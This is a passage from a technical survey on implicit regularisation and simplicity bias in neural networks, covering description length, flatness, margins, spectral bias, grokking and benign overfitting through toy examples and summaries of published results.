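The rescaling test divides the common input by ten in every example, including the test example. The model can still express the same functions, since a weight ten times as large makes up for the smaller input. But because the common feature is now weak, gradient descent nearly memorises the data, with a weight of 0.96 on each idiosyncratic input and 0.38 on the common one. The common-feature solution still uses one feature, and its description grows by at most the length needed to write down the factor of ten, but its squared norm has risen to 100, compared with 4 for memorisation.

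The squared norm correctly predicts what gradient descent does here, but only because both depend on the units in the same way. Anyone who calls the memorising function simple after the change must accept that measuring a quantity in different units can make a function simpler or more complicated. Practitioners usually bring all inputs to a similar scale, which removes the most arbitrary differences. This does not remove the problem for features that the network constructs itself, such as the shape of a wheel, because their strength depends on the architecture and the current weights.

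The rotation test multiplies every input vector by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects the input space without changing lengths or angles. Weights $Qw$ give the same outputs on the rotated data as $w$ gives on the original data, because $(Qw)\cdot(Qx) = w \cdot x$. The gradients rotate too, so gradient descent from zero makes the same predictions at every step. The squared norm, the Dirichlet energy and the trace of the Hessian also stay the same.

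But the common feature is now a mixture of all six inputs instead of a single input, so the function that uses only this feature has six non-zero weights. Describing it takes six numbers instead of the name of one input. For a CIFAR-10 image, it would take 3,072. Gradient descent favours the feature as strongly as before, so its preference cannot be for functions that use few inputs or have a short description in the given coordinates.

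The same argument applies to a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights, which are equally likely to point in any direction. It does not apply to convolutional networks, which rely on which pixels are neighbours, or to optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. The toy model with two factors per weight also depends on the coordinates, because each product belongs to one input. That model came close to using the common feature alone, so some learners do favour functions of few inputs. However, averaging gradients over examples is not enough to produce this preference.

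### Paying for a shared feature once

The best case for equating shared features with simplicity uses the minimum description length principle. On this principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete account of the training labels. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a model $p$ and then supplies whatever information about the labels the model leaves out. The total number of bits is

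$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the model's description and $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability it gives to the correct label.

With two equally common classes and no model, each label takes one bit to send. Suppose there are 1,000 possible features, so naming one takes about ten bits. Naming a feature that determines the labels of 500 examples saves the 500 bits needed to send them. If a feature determines only one label, sending the label itself takes fewer bits than naming the feature. The sender names a shared feature only once, and doing so saves bits on every label it predicts. In the first toy dataset, naming the common input takes 2.6 bits, listing the four labels takes 4, and naming the four idiosyncratic inputs takes 10.3.

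Under minimum description length, a feature that determines the label is worth including once the number of examples that share it exceeds the number of bits needed to describe it. In the toy model of gradient descent, a common feature of size $s$ accounts for half of the output once $1/s^2$ examples share it. In both rules, the number of examples must reach a fixed threshold. The rules select the same features if the strong features, those with large $s$, are also the ones with short descriptions.

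### More data and more complicated features

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that neural networks behave approximately as if they minimised this total length. The cost of describing a model is fixed, while the cost of its errors grows with the number of examples. A learner of this kind should therefore start with a crude but cheap feature and switch to a better, more expensive one when there is enough data to justify the cost. If the models cost $L_1$ and $L_2$ bits, and their errors cost $D_1$ and $D_2$ bits per label, the switch comes at

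$$N = \frac{L_2 - L_1}{D_1 - D_2}.$$

For instance, if a feature gives the right label 75 per cent of the time, specifying the labels still takes 0.81 bits each. A perfectly reliable feature that took 2,000 more bits to describe would make the total description shorter after about 2,500 examples. With very little data, describing any feature may take more bits than it saves, in which case memorising the labels gives the shortest description.

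To test this, Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least five. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the correct label and its colour did so 75 per cent of the time. With few examples the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In another experiment, shape was right only 85 per cent of the time. Colour alone did not predict the label, but a watermark at the edge of the image determined which label each colour indicated, so the two together always gave the correct label. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorise 100 arbitrary patterns. As predicted, the networks relied on shape with intermediate amounts of data and on the watermarks with more.

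When the researchers made colour less reliable, the networks stopped using it sooner, and when they added more watermark patterns to memorise, the networks used shape for longer. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched features gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch because it covers only models that use one kind of feature at a time. The experiments also used artificial images in which the features are easy to separate, so the predictions may not be as accurate for photographs.

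To measure $L(p)$ for each feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled the others so that only this one was informative, and trained fresh networks on larger and larger samples. At each size, they recorded how much worse the network predicted the next examples than a fully trained network did, and they took the sum of these differences as the model's description length. A simple model, in this sense, is one that the network can learn from few examples. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that this length depends on the learner, which may have arbitrary prior knowledge built into it. They suggest, for example, that pretraining shortens the description length of complicated features, so a pretrained network should adopt them with less data.

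### Whether description length passes the two tests

Description length fails the rotation test when the language lists the weight on each input coordinate. A better reply is that the recipient already has the training inputs, so the description can refer to them. In the first toy dataset, gradient descent's solution points exactly along the direction in which the training inputs are largest, so it can be described as that direction, scaled to fit the labels, plus one bit for which side is positive. When the inputs rotate, the direction rotates with them, and the description stays just as short. A shared feature can therefore have a short description relative to the data in any coordinates, provided it is strong enough to stand out among the inputs.

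This also explains why gradient descent does not find the solution that uses only the common feature. Part of that solution is at right angles to every training input, so the lengths of the training inputs and the angles between them are not enough to identify it.

But the reply does not deal with the rescaling test. If the common input is divided by ten, the same short description still picks out gradient descent's solution, so the solution is as simple as before by this measure. Yet it now nearly memorises the data and predicts far worse.

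The learner-relative measure of Marty and colleagues does respond to both changes in the right way. One can work it out for the toy model, with squared errors in place of bits. After $m$ examples, the output on a new one falls short of the correct value by $1/(1 + ms^2)$. Adding up the squares of these shortfalls as $m$ grows from zero gives about 1.6 when the common feature has size 1, and about 100 when it has size 0.1. Rotation does not change the sum. (For the networks in the digit experiments, this would hold only approximately, because they used an optimiser that adjusts each weight separately.)

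If a simple function is one that the network learns from few examples, simplicity no longer has a meaning independent of the network, and the claim that networks prefer simple functions comes close to saying that they prefer what they learn easily. The claim still has some content, because measurements of each feature alone correctly predicted which one the network would rely on when several were available, and those predictions could have failed. But it gives no separate reason for the preference. In the toy model, the network learns a strong common feature from few examples for the reason Chatterjee gave, which is that every example pushes the same weight in the same direction. Description length in this sense is a useful summary of the effect of shared gradients, but it is not a further cause of the preference.

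### Flat solutions and simple features

Flatness did not favour the common feature in the toy dataset, but some theorems connect flatness with simple features in networks with non-linear units. In *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether flatness of the loss around a network's weights leads to simple features. They study networks with one hidden layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent with fresh noise added to the labels at every step. For certain smooth activation functions, and when each example has at least as many input values as there are training examples, they prove that training ends at an exact fit with the smallest trace. At such a fit, all the hidden units respond identically to each training example, so the network relies on a single linear feature. In experiments with more examples than input values,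 the units collapsed into a few groups instead.

This links flatness to one kind of simplicity, but the single feature need not be shared across examples. If the inputs are linearly independent, some linear feature will fit any given set of labels, including random ones. On the second toy dataset, where the examples have nothing in common, the single feature would combine the four idiosyncratic inputs, so the network would have memorised the data in a very simple form.

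Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, come closer to connecting flatness with shared features. In their setting, the inputs are Gaussian and the labels depend on only a few directions among many, so the same directions matter for every example. Because moving weight between layers can make any solution flatter or sharper, they compare each solution at its flattest. They prove that exact fits whose hidden units point away from the relevant directions remain much sharper than the flattest fit. For ReLU networks, the ratio of their sharpness to that of the flattest fit grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors. If the labels also have little noise and the network can approximate the target closely, every solution whose sharpness is near the minimum predicts new data well.

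Earlier counterexamples, in which the flattest solutions predict badly, rely on inputs that take only a few discrete values. Vardhan and colleagues show that the required arrangements are very unlikely with Gaussian inputs. Their theorem therefore supports reading flatness as a sign of shared features when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels depend on a few common directions, but it does not imply that a flat solution is good when the labels lack that structure.

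## Whether training favours simpler decision boundaries

A decision boundary can be simple because it is straight, or because it is far from the training examples. In a linear model every boundary is straight, so one can be simpler than another only by being further from the examples. A network with hidden units can have a bent boundary, but training sometimes produces a straight one even when a bent one would be further from the examples.

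### The widest margin in a linear model

The margin of a linear classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. If one linear classifier gets all the training labels right, infinitely many usually do. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the one with the widest margin. Up to scale, its weights are

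$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

After $t$ steps the weights are $w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$, where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The final direction doesn't depend on the starting weights, or on the step size if it is small enough.

The logistic loss approaches zero as the outputs grow but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing. An example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its output grows in the right direction, so hard examples dominate late in training. If the example nearest the decision boundary has an output of size 10 and another has an output of size 20, the nearest one counts about 22,000 times as much. This ratio increases with the weights, until only the nearest examples, the support vectors, still affect the direction of the weights. The weights' earlier values become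 negligible by comparison. The final direction is therefore a sum of support vectors, each multiplied by its label and a non-negative number, which is also the condition for the widest margin.

In the first toy dataset, all four examples are support vectors, and $\hat{w}$ is the solution that gradient descent reaches with squared loss. It has a weight of 0.2 on each idiosyncratic input and 0.8 on the common one. Its margin is 1.12, compared with 1 for the common feature alone and 0.5 for memorisation. Maximising the margin is equivalent to minimising the norm, so the solution also depends on the units of the inputs.

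This result seems to conflict with the account based on shared features, because examples far from the boundary have no effect on the final direction, however many there are and however much they have in common. But training approaches that direction slowly. For almost all datasets, the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so halving it means squaring $t$, for instance from a thousand to a million. Practical training stops long before the limit, so the early phase, in which every example affects the direction, still influences the result.

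Meanwhile the loss falls much faster, in proportion to $1/t$. Soudry and colleagues use this contrast to explain why further training can improve a classifier that already fits every training example. The loss on held-out data may rise while accuracy improves, because larger weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks speeds up convergence to a rate of $\log t/\sqrt{t}$. They also showed that the result fails for losses that approach zero too slowly. The result is also specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam has a different bias.

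### Straight boundaries in two-layer networks

Networks with hidden units can fit linearly separable data with either a straight or a bent boundary. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied networks with one hidden layer of Leaky ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and multiply negative ones by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For these networks, "margin" means the smallest value of $y_i f(x_i)$ after rescaling the parameter vector to length 1, which is different from distance in input space.

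Their main theorem concerns symmetric data, in which every example $x$ has a partner $-x$ with the opposite label. If the starting weights are small enough, training with very small steps ends at the linear classifier with the widest margin. The proof follows the whole course of training. While the weights are near zero, so are all the outputs, and every example has an equal say in the gradient. Each hidden unit then turns towards the average

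$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

or towards its opposite. This is the average step from the first toy dataset, so the straight boundary originates in the same averaging that favours shared features. From then on, the network behaves as if it had only two units, which turn towards the widest-margin direction $w^*$ and its opposite. Their combined output is proportional to $w^* \cdot x$, because the bends in the two units cancel out. The argument needs at least one unit of each kind, and with ten hidden units this happens with a probability of 99.8 per cent.

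For symmetric data, the straight boundary also has the widest margin of any boundary the network can produce, so the theorem doesn't show whether training favours straight boundaries or wide margins. Lyu and colleagues distinguished the two possibilities by adding three positive examples to an arbitrary linearly separable dataset. One lies far from the boundary along $w^*$. The other two lie just on the positive side of the boundary, far apart in opposite directions. The distant example dominates the average gradient and turns the hidden units towards $w^*$. The network still ends with a straight boundary, although a bent one would now have a wider margin.

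Here training favours straightness over margin, which Lyu and colleagues describe as an extreme simplicity bias. However, both theorems require very small starting weights and data that a straight boundary can separate. Earlier work without these restrictions shows only that, once a network of this general type fits its data well enough, gradient descent approaches a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for the widest margin. Bent boundaries with poor margins can also satisfy those conditions.

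### Two boundaries for five clusters

A network with a straight decision boundary can generalise well and still be easy to fool. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer, from small starting weights, on data that form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are at right angles to each other and have length $\sqrt{d}$. Each example is a centre plus Gaussian noise, and its label depends only on its cluster. Li and colleagues proved that the weights of every hidden unit that counts towards the positive class end up close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and that the same holds for the negative class.

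Suppose there are five clusters, and the first three are positive. Up to scale, the trained network computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((\mu_1+\mu_2+\mu_3)\cdot x\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big((\mu_4+\mu_5)\cdot x\big).$$

At the centre of the first cluster, the first term is $d$ and the second is zero, so the network correctly classifies it as positive. Subtracting $c(\mu_1+\mu_2+\mu_3)$ from the input and adding $c(\mu_4+\mu_5)$ lowers the first term to $(1-3c)d$ and raises the second to $2cd$, so the classification changes once $c$ exceeds one fifth. At $c = 1/5$, the change to the input has length $\sqrt{d/5}$, or about $0.45\sqrt{d}$.

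Another classifier could return the label of the cluster whose centre is nearest. Its boundary is more complicated, with several flat pieces that meet at angles. But each centre is $\sqrt{2d}$ away from the nearest centre of the other class, and the boundary runs halfway between them, so an input at a centre has to move about $0.71\sqrt{d}$ to change the answer. With 100 clusters, this distance stays the same, while the distance for the averaging network falls to $0.1\sqrt{d}$. The averaging network is vulnerable because small changes along every cluster's direction add up to a large change in its output.

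Li and colleagues proved this in general. The trained network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but an attacker can change almost all its answers with perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, even though networks exist that withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$. The proof requires the number of dimensions $d$ to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters $k$, which is a very strong condition.

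The preference for the simpler boundary also depends on the labels, and gradient descent can learn the more complicated boundary from the same data if the labels require it to distinguish the clusters. Li and colleagues proved that when each example is labelled with its cluster instead of its class, the same kind of training finds a separate feature for each cluster, and the resulting network withstands changes of order $\sqrt{d}$ to its input. They also compared the two kinds of label in experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 networks trained on all ten classes were more robust at telling two groups of classes apart than networks trained only on the two group labels.

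### What networks learn first

These theorems describe where training ends up in special cases. Most of the evidence about ordinary networks concerns the order in which they learn different functions. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) asked how much of a network's early performance a linear classifier could explain. They trained networks without explicit regularisation on four two-class problems: digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, CIFAR-10 animals against objects, the first five CIFAR-10 classes against the last five, and an artificial problem with a sinusoidal component.

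Their measure uses mutual information, $I(F;Y)$, which is the number of bits that a network's predictions $F$ reveal about the labels $Y$. If $L$ stands for the predictions of a linear classifier, then $I(F;Y \mid L)$ is what the network still reveals to someone who already knows $L$. The difference

$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for. At the point where the network had become as good as the linear classifier, this part made up between 74 and 80 per cent of the total. As a control, they replaced the linear classifier with one that was equally accurate but made its mistakes at random. This accounted for between 2 and 52 per cent, depending on the problem.

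The linear stage covers only a small part of what some networks learn. The best linear classifier is right about 58 per cent of the time when telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, while an 18-layer network is right over 90 per cent of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore looked for later stages, using convolutional networks with two, four and six layers as the simpler models. These accounted for 68 to 72 per cent of the large network's success at the corresponding points in training, against 20 to 40 per cent for the controls. The stages were less distinct than the linear one, and Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity.

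They also warn that a network can agree with a linear classifier without having a straight boundary. In one example, where the data lay almost along a line, the network closely agreed with a linear classifier on the data after a few hundred steps, but the network's boundary was strongly curved elsewhere. The experiments therefore show that the function learned early in training is simple where there are data, but they don't establish whether its boundary is simple as a whole.

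Networks also tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman and colleagues (2019) trained a ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes.

Averaging gradients offers an explanation. Suppose the examples lie in a ring, and a step that raises the output on one example by 1 also raises it by 0.4 on each of its two neighbours. If all the targets are equal, the steps for the two neighbours add 0.8 to each output, so it rises by 1.8. If the targets alternate in sign, the neighbours' steps subtract 0.8, so each output moves only 0.2 in the right direction. The network therefore learns the smooth pattern nine times as fast. The activation function influences how strongly neighbouring examples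 affect each other. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) predicted that hat-shaped units, whose output rises and then falls back to zero, would remove the bias towards smooth patterns, and its experiments confirmed this.

### Averages before finer detail

Other work examines which properties of the data a network uses, rather than the shape of the function it learns. The simplest properties of a class of images are its mean, the average value of each pixel, and its covariance, which measures how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

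Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of it, always from the same starting weights, and tested each trained network on real images. The first imitation was Gaussian noise with the correct mean and covariance for each class. The other two came from image-generating models and were increasingly realistic. For about 50 steps, training on the Gaussian images gave the same test accuracy as training on real ones, so the mean and covariance of each class were enough to account for the network's accuracy during that period. The more realistic imitations matched the real images for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

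In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones. In one experiment, they adjusted the pixel values of each image so that every pixel had the distribution typical of another class, though a person would still recognise the original object. Between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, the networks tended to assign the altered images to the other class, most often at about step 512. In another experiment, artificial images had the right mean and covariance for a class but were otherwise as random as possible. The networks classified these images well early in training, even though the imitations of CIFAR-10 images looked nothing like their classes, and badly later.

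Belrose and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They proved that the frequencies of short sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) play the same mathematical role in text as means and covariances do in images. They then tested the Pythia language models on artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. As training continued, the models' loss on this text fell, rose, and then fell even further. Belrose and colleagues attribute the last fall to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the pattern from its input.

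Learning simple statistics first does not necessarily mean favouring simple boundaries. Refinetti and colleagues showed this with a single neuron, whose boundary stays straight throughout training. Early on, its weights pointed along the difference between the class means. They then changed direction to account for the covariances, and finally for higher-order statistics.

The early stages of learning may also make the later ones possible. According to *Sliding down the stairs* (2024), learning from higher-order statistics alone is computationally hard for stochastic gradient descent, but it becomes much faster if the relevant directions correlate with directions the network can find from simpler statistics. On this account, learning simple statistics early helps a network because it leads to the complicated features, not because the network stays simple.

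### How much of the early simplicity survives

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that networks keep what they learn early in training. In their experiments, the part of a network's success that the linear classifier accounted for levelled off and did not shrink, even once the network fitted every example. The experiments with artificial images seem to contradict this, because the networks lost their ability to classify by means and covariances alone. Both findings can be true, because features that artificial images separate occur together in real ones. In a real photograph of a ship, for example, the blue background appears with the shape of the hull, so a network that switches from colour to shape can still get right the images that a linear classifier gets right.

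The final boundary can be as complicated as the labels require. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a network on points in a disc, labelled by which side of a sine curve they were on, with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. The network's boundary was almost straight at first, then followed the curve, and finally bent around the mislabelled points. The networks that fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 must also have ended with very irregular boundaries. The theorem of Lyu and colleagues guarantees a straight final boundary only because a straight boundary can fit their data.

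Recent work on language models also suggests that how they generalise depends heavily on the data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss experiments in which the range of sentence structures in the training text determined whether models learned hierarchical rules of grammar or superficial shortcuts. They also report that, near the threshold at which an ability emerges, models that differ only in random details of training can fall into groups that generalise differently. A general preference for simple functions would not by itself predict which group a model falls into. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence of its effects, but that researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because of the cost.

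### When memorisation comes first

Networks do not always start by learning a simple function that generalises. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network fitted nearly all its training examples within 1,000 steps, but took almost a million to approach the same accuracy on the other half. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

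In the complete table for addition modulo 97, every first number occurs exactly once with every answer, and so does every second number, so neither number alone helps predict the answer. If a network learns simple statistics first because they are useful, it has no useful ones to learn here. This explains why training on the task does not begin with a successful simple stage, but not why the network eventually finds the rule.

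Large starting weights can cause a similar delay even in a linear model. With squared loss, starting the fifth weight at −3 in the first toy dataset made the model permanently wrong on the test example. With logistic loss and the same starting weight, the model classifies all the training examples correctly after one step, but it gets the test example right only when the common weight exceeds 3. This takes about 360 steps with a step size of 0.1, or about 14,500 if the fifth weight starts at −6. The model always gets the test example right eventually because the common weight keeps growing, but the delay rises exponentially with the size of the negative starting weight.

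In networks with hidden units, the starting weights can also change the solution training reaches. Lyu and colleagues' argument depends on small starting weights, which allow the hidden units to turn towards the average of the examples. Large starting weights hardly change during training, so the units mostly keep their random directions. Nakkiran and colleagues compared two starting points for the same network, both with 88 per cent accuracy on the training set. One came from 100 steps of ordinary training, and the other from fitting the training set together with extra, randomly labelled points. From the second starting point, further training fitted the training set completely but did not improve accuracy on new data.

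### A matrix problem that no norm describes

In the linear models considered so far, gradient descent ends at a solution with a small norm. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that this description fails for a simple problem with more than one layer. The task is to fill in the missing entry $w$ of the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} w & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

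The model is a product of two or more square matrices, and gradient descent adjusts them so that their product matches the three known entries. Any value of the unknown entry $w$ gives a perfect fit. The sum of squared entries is smallest at $w = 0$, and very large values of $w$ make the matrix large under every norm.

Suppose the product matrix starts with a positive determinant, as it does in about half of random starts, and the layers start out balanced in size. With very small steps, the determinant then stays positive throughout training. For a two-by-two matrix, this means the product of the diagonal entries must exceed the product of the other two. When training has brought the off-diagonal entries to 1 and the lower-right entry to 0.01, the missing entry must be larger than 100. As the lower-right entry approaches zero, the missing entry and every norm of the matrix grow without limit.

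The rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent rows, describes the outcome better than the norm does. A matrix with rows (100, 1) and (1, 0.01) has rank one, because the second row is a hundredth of the first. No exact solution has rank one, but training brings the matrix ever closer to one that does. Lyu and colleagues cite several studies in which gradient descent on products of matrices finds solutions of gradually increasing rank. The matrix problem is therefore evidence against small norms as a general account of implicit regularisation, but it is compatible with a simplicity bias if simplicity is measured by rank.

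### Estimating implicit regularisation from gradients

Instead of deriving a preference mathematically, one can try to measure it. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, ask which penalty term, if added to the loss, would make a network's final weights optimal. At such weights the gradients of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ and the penalty $\mathcal{R}$ must cancel:

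$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \nabla \mathcal{R}(\theta).$$

The researcher proposes a family of penalties and finds the one that comes closest to satisfying this equation. In a second version of the method, the researcher compares each training update with the gradient of the loss and attributes the difference to the penalty.

The first toy dataset shows how the method works. Suppose we stop gradient descent with squared loss when the output on every training example has size 0.9. The weights are then 0.18 on each idiosyncratic input and 0.72 on the common one, and the remaining gradient points in exactly the same direction as the weights. A penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ with $\lambda = 0.14$ balances it, so stopping here has the same effect as that much weight decay. Rudoler and colleagues used the method to recover both this known effect of early stopping and penalties they had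 added on purpose. They also used it to estimate how strongly dropout, which switches off random units during training, penalises large weights in deep networks, where no exact formula is available.

The method can only find penalties in the family that the researcher proposes. Rudoler and colleagues also note that a penalty can match the gradients closely without reproducing the original network when they retrain with it, so they recommend retraining as a separate check.

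More fundamentally, gradient matching does not detect how training selects among exact fits in interpolating networks. If training on the toy dataset continues until the fit is exact, the gradient of the loss vanishes and the estimated $\lambda$ falls to zero, even though gradient descent has selected the smallest-norm solution from infinitely many exact fits because of where it started. Comparing the updates with the gradient does not reveal this selection either, because plain gradient descent follows the gradient exactly. Gradient matching can still measure the effects of early stopping, dropout and similar departures from plain gradient descent.

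## How a network can fit wrong labels and still predict well

A network that fits every training example, including those with wrong labels, has zero training error. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, in both the training set and new data, even the best possible classifier disagrees with 10 per cent of new labels. The network's generalisation gap is therefore at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it trains on. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that no theorem can then explain the network's success by showing that the gap is small. An explanation has to show why the test error can still be close to the lowest achievable.

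### One wrong label

Suppose the first training example in the first toy dataset has the label −1 instead of 1. Three examples now push the common weight up at the start of training and one pushes it down. Let $c$ be the common weight once the model fits all four labels exactly. The idiosyncratic weights must make up the difference, so they are $1 - c$ for each correctly labelled example and $-1 - c$ for the mislabelled one. Gradient descent from zero ends at a weighted sum of the training inputs, which in this dataset means that the common weight equals the sum of the four idiosyncratic ones:

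$$c = 3(1 - c) + (-1 - c), \quad\text{so}\quad c = \tfrac{2}{5}.$$

The wrong label halves the common weight, from 0.8 to 0.4. The model fits the mislabelled example by giving its idiosyncratic feature a weight of −1.4, which outweighs the common feature's 0.4 and makes the output −1. On the test example, the output is −0.4, which still has the correct sign. Logistic loss gives the same decision boundary, because all four examples are support vectors.

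With $m$ examples, a common feature of size $s$ and a share $q$ of wrong labels, the output on a new example, multiplied by its true label, is

$$(1 - 2q)\,\frac{ms^2}{1 + ms^2}.$$

For 100 examples with one wrong label and $s = 1$, the shared feature's weight is 98/101, or 0.97, compared with 0.99 when all the labels are right. The mislabelled example's idiosyncratic feature has a weight of −1.97, which affects only examples with that feature. A new example gets the wrong answer only if it has the feature at about half strength or more.

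The sign stays correct as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. As the number of examples grows, the output approaches $1 - 2q$, which is the best prediction under squared error if new labels are wrong at the same rate. The model's error on new data therefore approaches the minimum, even though the model has fitted all the noise.

### Many weak directions

New examples in the toy model share no idiosyncratic features with the training examples, whereas real inputs usually overlap a little. Suppose instead that the idiosyncratic part of each example is a random vector of length about 1 in a space of $N$ dimensions. Two such vectors are nearly perpendicular when $N$ is large. With 100 examples, one wrong label and $N = 10{,}000$, the memorised weights typically shift the output on a new example by about 0.02, which is negligible compared with 0.97. With fewer dimensions, the overlap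 grows and the memorised label distorts predictions more.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm exact fit predicts nearly as well as the best linear model. The answer depends on the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances of the inputs along its eigenvectors, from the strongest direction to the weakest. Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions remain after the $k$ strongest:

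$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If one remaining eigenvalue is much larger than the sum of the others, both ranks are close to 1.

Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least $bm$, where $b$ is a constant. This separates the strong directions, along which the model can learn, from the weak ones, in which it can hide noise. If $k^*$ is a small enough fraction of $m$, the extra squared error caused by label noise is, up to constant factors, the variance of the noise multiplied by

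$$\frac{k^*}{m} + \frac{m}{R_{k^*}}.$$

The first term is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ weights from $m$ noisy examples. The second is the error from memorising noise, which is small when the weak directions far outnumber the examples. Bartlett and colleagues call overfitting benign if both terms and $r_0/m$ tend to zero as $m$ grows. The condition on $r_0$ keeps the total variance of the inputs small enough, relative to the variance in the strongest direction, for the model to recover the true pattern.

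The toy model with random idiosyncratic parts and $s = 1$ meets these conditions. Its covariance has one eigenvalue of 1, for the common feature, and $N$ eigenvalues of $1/N$. Therefore $r_0 = 2$ and $R_1 = N$, and $k^* = 1$ once $N$ exceeds $bm$. The noise terms are then $1/m$ and $m/N$, and both vanish as $m$ grows if $N$ grows faster than $m$.

Eigenvalues that fall as $1/k^2$ do not meet the conditions. The eigenvalues after the $k$-th add up to about $1/k$, so $r_k$ is roughly $k$ and $k^*$ is roughly $bm$. There are too few weak directions to spread the noise across, and the error from the noise does not vanish with more data. Overfitting is also harmful when all the eigenvalues are equal and there are only as many directions as examples.

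In a fixed space of infinitely many dimensions, few spectra make overfitting benign. Eigenvalues of $1/(k \ln^2(k+1))$ do, but the noise terms then shrink only in proportion to $1/\ln m$, which is still 0.07 for a million examples. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the number of dimensions is finite but very large. Even if the eigenvalues fall exponentially, adding a little equal variance in every direction can make overfitting benign. This requires the number of dimensions to grow faster than $m$, and the total added variance to be small compared with $m$ but not exponentially small.

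Bartlett and colleagues warn that their theorems do not directly cover deep networks. Very wide networks can behave almost as if they were linear in their parameters, but even then they violate an assumption of the proof. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), the theory is far less developed outside linear regression, even for linear classifiers. Experiments with deep networks are also less encouraging than the toy model. When Zhang and colleagues randomised more of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily, so the memorised labels probably did some harm.

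### A simple part and a spiky part

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint*, describe a benign fit as the sum of two functions,

$$\hat{f} = \hat{f}_0 + \Delta.$$

The simple part $\hat{f}_0$ (a smooth function, for instance) does not fit the training data exactly. The spiky part $\Delta$ is complex and makes up the difference, but it hardly affects the test error. In the toy model, $\hat{f}_0$ is the common weight and $\Delta$ is the idiosyncratic weights. With 100 examples and one wrong label, $\hat{f}_0$ contributes 0.97 in the correct direction on every example. $\Delta$ adds the missing 0.03 on the correctly labelled examples, subtracts 1.97 on the mislabelled one, and contributes almost nothing on new examples.

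Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin cite evidence from deep networks that compressing a trained network often barely changes its test error. This shows that much of the detail in the weights is unnecessary for prediction, but not that the discarded detail fitted the noise. Chatterjee and Zielinski's half-noise ImageNet experiment is a more direct test, because it prevented the network from memorising the noise, and this hardly changed test accuracy.

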